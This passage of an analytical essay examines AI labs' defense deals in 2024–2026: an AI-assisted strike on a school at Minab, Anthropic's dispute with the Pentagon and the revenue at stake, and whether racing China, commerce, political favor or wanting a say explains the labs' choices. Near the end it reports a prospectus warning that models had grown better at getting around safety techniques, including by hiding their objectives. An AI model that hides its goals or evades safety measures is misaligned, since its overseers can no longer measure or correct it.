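Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images or public information about the school that an ordinary internet search could have found. But according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg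 linked to staff cuts.

The two accounts are consistent. People left a false entry in a database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people approved the strike without catching the error. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. But speed made checking harder. If a reviewer needed half an hour to compare each of 1,000 targets with recent images, the job would take 500 hours, or about 24 hours of nonstop work for 21 people.

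The Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Better image recognition would not necessarily have helped at Minab, because the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, and the planners were wrong about what it was. A language model might have found the analyst's note if it had been connected to the right files. Neither Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare nor OpenAI's would have prevented the strike, because both allow a person to approve a bad recommendation.

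No public evidence connects Claude to the choice of the school. In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). This is consistent with Anthropic's statements in court that it can't see how the Pentagon uses its models. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). That is hard to assess without the Pentagon's findings, because the software may have worked as designed and still made staff more likely to trust an old record.

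A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lawmakers said an investigator submitted a first version of the official report in April and Central Command then held it, according to Egypt Independent. Lawmakers publicly demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. Newsweek (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, more than three weeks after the vote.

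## What the deals show about racing as a motive

Four motives could explain the labs' turn to defense work: racing China, competing with one another for customers, seeking political favor, and wanting a say in how the military uses AI. Executives' accounts can't settle the question, because a patriotic reason is easier to give in public than a commercial one. A more useful test is to work out what a lab with each motive would have done, then compare that with what the labs charged, when they acted, which limits they kept, and what revenue they gave up.

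| Motive | Price | Timing | Limits on use | Revenue given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing China | Low, to get AI into use quickly | Soon after Chinese advances | Dropped if they slow the military down | Sales that help China |
| Competing for customers | Low at first, higher once customers depend on the product | Soon after a rival's deal or a new government program | Dropped if a rival offers looser terms | None, unless it brings in more business elsewhere |
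| Seeking political favor | Low, with publicity for the administration | After an election, or when officials ask | Dropped if officials object | Sales that officials dislike |
| Wanting a say | No clear prediction | Before the military settles its own rules | Kept, even at a cost | Contracts that would breach the limits |

Only the first two motives can amount to racing, and only if the lab also gave up some caution.

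Price is a poor test of motive because a low price fits any of the first three. In March 2026, just after the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the supply chain risk designation, the company offered to keep supplying its models to the military "at nominal cost," with support from its engineers. It said it didn't want troops to lose important tools during major combat operations. The offer may have been patriotic, but it would also have made Claude harder for a rival to replace. Anthropic was evidently trying to calm the administration too, since the same statement apologized for the tone of an angry internal post.

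The prices that followed the one-dollar offers are more informative. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were charging agencies for use, as one would expect if the offers were meant to win customers.

### The Pentagon money as a share of revenue

Anthropic's court declarations and its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, show how much Pentagon money mattered to one lab. Its Pentagon award had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported revenue of $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, just before the award. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, put revenue for all of 2025 at nearly $4.6 billion, 12 times the previous year's.

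Anthropic had more to lose by March 2026. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, told the court he expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard. He had forecast more than $500 million a year from the public sector as a whole. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $19 billion that month, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Posts $19B in Revenue as Talks With the Pentagon Resume*.

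| Government money | Anthropic's revenue at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million: one year of the Pentagon ceiling | $2.4 billion: first half of 2025, doubled | 4.2% |
| $100 million: one year of the Pentagon ceiling | $4.6 billion: all of 2025 | 2.2% |
| $2 million: the sum committed at signing | $4.6 billion: all of 2025 | 0.04% |
| $150 million: expected annual loss of Pentagon work | $19 billion: annualized, March 2026 | 0.8% |
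| $500 million: public-sector forecast for 2026 | $19 billion: annualized, March 2026 | 2.6% |

Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, gave a higher estimate of the Pentagon work at risk, hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 alone. Even $500 million would have been less than 3% of annualized revenue. Both executives were trying to persuade a judge that the government had seriously harmed the company, so they had no reason to understate the losses.

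Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract was a minor source of income. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure that year, or about $20 million a day. The $2 million the Pentagon committed would have covered less than two and a half hours of that spending.

But these shares are small partly because Anthropic grew so fast. Its revenue in 2024 was only about $380 million, judging by Dina's figures, and $100 million a year would have been about a quarter of that. Anthropic began preparing for government work in 2023 and made its first exceptions for intelligence agencies in June 2024. At the time, it could reasonably have expected government to become a large part of its business.

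The company also depended heavily on a few customers. Two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. They spent an average of roughly $550 million each, about what Ramasamy expected from the entire public sector in 2026. Many of its largest customers had no long-term contract and could stop spending at any time. These risks gave the company a good commercial reason to look for new kinds of customers, regardless of its views on China.

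### What a government customer is worth

A government contract can be worth more than it pays if it reassures other buyers. Banks and hospitals may trust a model more if the Pentagon has approved it for classified data. The best evidence for this is what happened when Anthropic lost the government's approval.

Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, described the damage in a declaration summarized by The Standard. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, costing Anthropic more than $100 million in expected business. The dispute also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. A customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut another from $10 million to $5 million. These sums total about $300 million, twice the annual loss that Ramasamy expected at the Pentagon,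 although some of the deals were only delayed. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic to express doubts about being associated with it.

Rao estimated that Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon. He thought the government's actions could reduce the company's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars."

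These figures probably exaggerate the value of having the government as a customer. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a security risk, which hurts a company's reputation much more than never having sold to the Pentagon. A bank that would avoid a blacklisted supplier might not care whether an ordinary one has military contracts.

The long-term stake was larger. Ramasamy expected public-sector business to reach multiple billions of dollars within five years, and it had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cited unnamed insiders who thought the blacklisting could cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts. If public-sector revenue rose steadily from $500 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2031, it would total $10.5 billion over those six years, so the insiders were probably also counting a lot of business with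 contractors.

Commerce is a plausible motive even though the 2025 contracts paid little. In January 2025, Anthropic hired Ramasamy from Amazon Web Services to run its public-sector sales and build a team that would sell to federal, state and local agencies, according to Washington Technology's *AI startup Anthropic to build out public sector team* (2025). City governments have no part in a military contest with China, and selling to them does little to please the president.

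### The announcements around the 2024 election

AI labs made four defense announcements in the six weeks around the presidential election of November 5, 2024. OpenAI published its national security values on October 24, and Meta opened Llama to defense agencies on November 4. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced their partnership on November 7, and OpenAI and Anduril announced theirs on December 4. The timing could suggest that the labs were positioning themselves for a Trump presidency.

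The preparations started too early for the 2024 election to explain them. OpenAI removed its military ban in January 2024, Anthropic wrote exceptions into its rules in June, and Meta had lined up 14 partners before the election. Of the four labs that loosened their published rules in 2024 and early 2025, only Google did so after the election. The Pentagon's program for frontier AI also began before the election, in October 2024, according to its former technical lead.

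Biden's national security memorandum explains the cluster better. It directed agencies to buy more commercial AI, which gave labs an obvious reason to announce that they were ready to supply it. This fits competition for customers, but it also fits a milder version of seeking political favor, because a lab that didn't know who would win the election could expect either candidate to welcome help for the military. Companies also choose when to announce deals, so the dates of the work don't rule out politics as a reason for the publicity.

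The desire for political favor explains some of what the labs did in 2025 better than racing does. Google dropped its weapons pledge two weeks after Trump's inauguration, and the labs presented their nearly free offers as support for his AI Action Plan. If officials added xAI to the Pentagon's awards as a favor to Elon Musk, that is evidence about the officials' motives rather than xAI's, because xAI would have wanted the contract anyway.

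The timing of the labs' decisions gives only limited support to the idea that they were racing China. Meta acted three days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama, though it must have been planning its announcement before then. Google changed its principles about two weeks after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled much more expensive American ones, and Demis Hassabis pointed to capable Chinese models when he defended the change. OpenAI's edit in January 2024 and Anthropic's exceptions that June don't coincide with any comparable event.

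Some of the timing doesn't fit a simple contest between labs either. In April 2025, Google joined Palantir and Anthropic in a partnership to bring Claude to federal agencies, four months before it launched its own Gemini for Government. FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership* describes a "race" to deploy AI in government that centered on security authorization. Google's cloud business could profit from that race even when an agency chose a competitor's model.

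### Limits dropped and limits kept

None of the labs cited another lab's looser terms as the reason for loosening their own rules in 2024 and 2025. Google came closest when it mentioned a global competition for AI leadership, which could include both Chinese companies and OpenAI.

Competition can still weaken limits even if nobody mentions it, because the customer can compare offers. Pete Hegseth made such a comparison in February 2026, when he told Dario Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, and accepted a much weaker limit on autonomous weapons than Anthropic was defending. Google followed in April with an even more permissive contract.

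These two agreements are the best evidence that competition between labs reduced caution. They could also be explained by a wish for political favor, because the government had just shown that it would punish a company for refusing. But OpenAI also opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, which a company interested only in taking a rival's customers would not have done.

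Anthropic's refusal fits the wish for a say better than the other three motives. A lab that mainly wanted military speed, federal sales or the president's approval would have accepted the clause. Anthropic also knew the risk. According to its complaint, a Pentagon source had told reporters in mid-February that the department was close to designating the company and would make it "pay a price."

Anthropic may have underestimated that risk. The Anthropic complaint quotes an official who said the Pentagon was still talking to the company only because "we need them and we need them now." Anthropic could reasonably have thought that a customer so dependent on Claude would give way.

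The refusal was also popular. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* cited credit card data from about 28 million US consumers showing a surge in new Claude subscribers between the first reports of the dispute and Amodei's public refusal. Anthropic may therefore have known before it refused that many consumers were on its side. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, ChatGPT uninstalls jumped 295% in a day, and Claude downloads rose 51% over the weekend.

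By April, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion. Most of the growth came from businesses, and Claude Code, its programming tool, was a major reason for it. There is little sign that the refusal caused much of this growth, and the company could not have counted on it in February. In October, Anthropic still warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

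The two limits had caused Anthropic few problems until the Pentagon objected to them. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, neither had slowed the military's adoption of Claude. He also revealed that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The offer makes sense for a company that wants to influence how these weapons are built, but not for one that wants to keep AI out of them. It could also come from a company that wants the research contract or fears that China will build the weapons first.

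Google also gave up some business when it withdrew from a Pentagon drone competition after an ethics review. The whole competition was worth $100 million, a trivial sum for Google, so the withdrawal is weaker evidence of its priorities than Anthropic's refusal is of Anthropic's.

### The cutoff of Chinese-owned firms

Anthropic already banned customers in China, but Chinese companies could get around the ban by buying through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any company more than half owned by firms based in China or another unsupported country, wherever the company operates. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that this could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and that it also covered customers who used Claude through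 a cloud provider.

Anthropic has given two estimates of the cost. An executive told the Financial Times at the time that it would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars," according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). In February 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had given up "several hundred million dollars," which sounds like more. The estimate may have grown with the company's sales, or Amodei may have rounded up during an argument about his patriotism. Outsiders can't check either figure, and the period they cover is unclear.

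If refusing Chinese-owned customers cost Anthropic $200 million a year, that would be twice the most it could have earned annually from its Pentagon agreement. It would also equal 4.3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

Competition for customers doesn't easily explain Anthropic's cutoff, because the executive accepted that competitors would get some of the business. Semafor described it as the first time an American AI company had limited sales in this way, so Anthropic wasn't following another lab. Anthropic's main argument was that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, which might let the Chinese military benefit from Claude.

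Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the ban. It warned that Chinese companies could train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, and then compete with it around the world. If that happened, Anthropic could lose much more than a few hundred million dollars. The ban may also have appealed to officials, since it came two months after the Pentagon's award. But the government had not required it, and if Anthropic hoped for lasting goodwill, it was disappointed within six months.

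Anthropic's ban is the best evidence from any lab's decisions in this period that rivalry with China influenced what a lab did as well as what it said. It is not evidence of racing, because Anthropic added a restriction instead of dropping one, and the ban did nothing to speed up its work. A lab that cared only about speed would have kept the $200 million, which would have paid for about ten days of computing at Anthropic's 2025 rate.

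### Evidence of caution

Safety testing counts against racing if it delays a release or allows outsiders to find problems the lab would rather ignore. Anthropic had four arrangements of this kind with governments in 2024:

- **British testing:** The UK's AI Safety Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.
- **American testing:** In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.
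- **Research on testing methods:** Anthropic joined the US institute's consortium, which worked on ways to evaluate AI.
- **Nuclear risks:** According to its complaint, Anthropic was the first frontier lab to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment.

An AI lab can't do some tests alone, such as the Energy Department's check of whether a model gives away dangerous nuclear information. The tester has to know which information is secret and whether the model's answer is correct, and few people outside the government's weapons laboratories know both.

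These arrangements are evidence of caution, but they were voluntary, and none appears to have given a government the power to stop a release. They also fit other motives. A lab that works with officials on safety gets to know future customers and gains experience with classified systems. In 2025, after its work with the Energy Department, Anthropic expanded access to Claude at one of the department's nuclear weapons laboratories. Testing can also give a lab influence, because officials who rely on its help to measure risks may listen to its views on how to limit them.

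The tests also had little to do with how the military uses AI. The Energy Department's evaluation might show that Claude won't help a terrorist build a bomb, but it wouldn't show whether Claude summarizes intelligence reports accurately. AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, who called independent assessment an "existing core requirement of military and safety-critical systems" and thought nobody had properly assessed the systems in the 2025 awards. The Pentagon's own tests of new Claude models partly address her concern in Anthropic's case.

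A lab's decision not to release a model is a stronger sign of caution. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and let selected companies use it to secure their software. Quartz noted that some observers were skeptical, since publicizing a model's dangers also brings attention to a company that plans to sell shares. Still, Anthropic gave up sales to the public for a time while its competitors kept releasing models.

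Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they were safe "may decline as a result." It is still building more capable models, which is a reason to suspect racing in AI development, but the warning does not connect racing to any defense contract.

### Building AI or adopting it

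The defense deals mainly helped agencies use models that the labs had already built. In its July 2025 announcement, the CDAO described the awards as a way to speed up the Pentagon's "adoption of advanced AI capabilities." Anthropic agreed to exchange performance data and feedback with the Pentagon for the same purpose. Fine-tuning Anthropic's prototypes on Pentagon data takes much less work than training a new frontier model.

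The money could not have sped up model building by much. At Anthropic's 2025 spending rate, a full year of the Pentagon ceiling would have paid for five days of computing and infrastructure, and the entire public-sector forecast for 2026 would have paid for about 25. Government business can still help pay for new models indirectly, as any large source of expected revenue can, because investors may give a company more money now if they expect large contracts later. Rao told the court that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise funds.

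Data and political support could also help. The four Pentagon agreements provide for sharing data in both directions, so what the labs learn from military users might improve later models. xAI got the clearest political help when the Justice Department cited Grok's military use while trying to stop a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power one of the company's data centers. Without power, xAI couldn't train models there. But this help came in June 2026, long after xAI had sought government work, so it is weak evidence of why xAI wanted that work.

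Neither the notice of OpenAI's contract, which DefenseScoop quotes, nor the statement of purpose in the documents that The Intercept obtained mentions human-level AI or a date by which it might arrive. If the Pentagon had been racing to obtain human-level AI, one might expect its officials to have mentioned that goal when they justified the awards.

The labs made such forecasts much more readily when they asked the government for export controls, data centers or lighter regulation. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. Four months later it signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon that would run past that date. But the work the two sides described publicly did not cover how the military would control a system more capable than its own experts.
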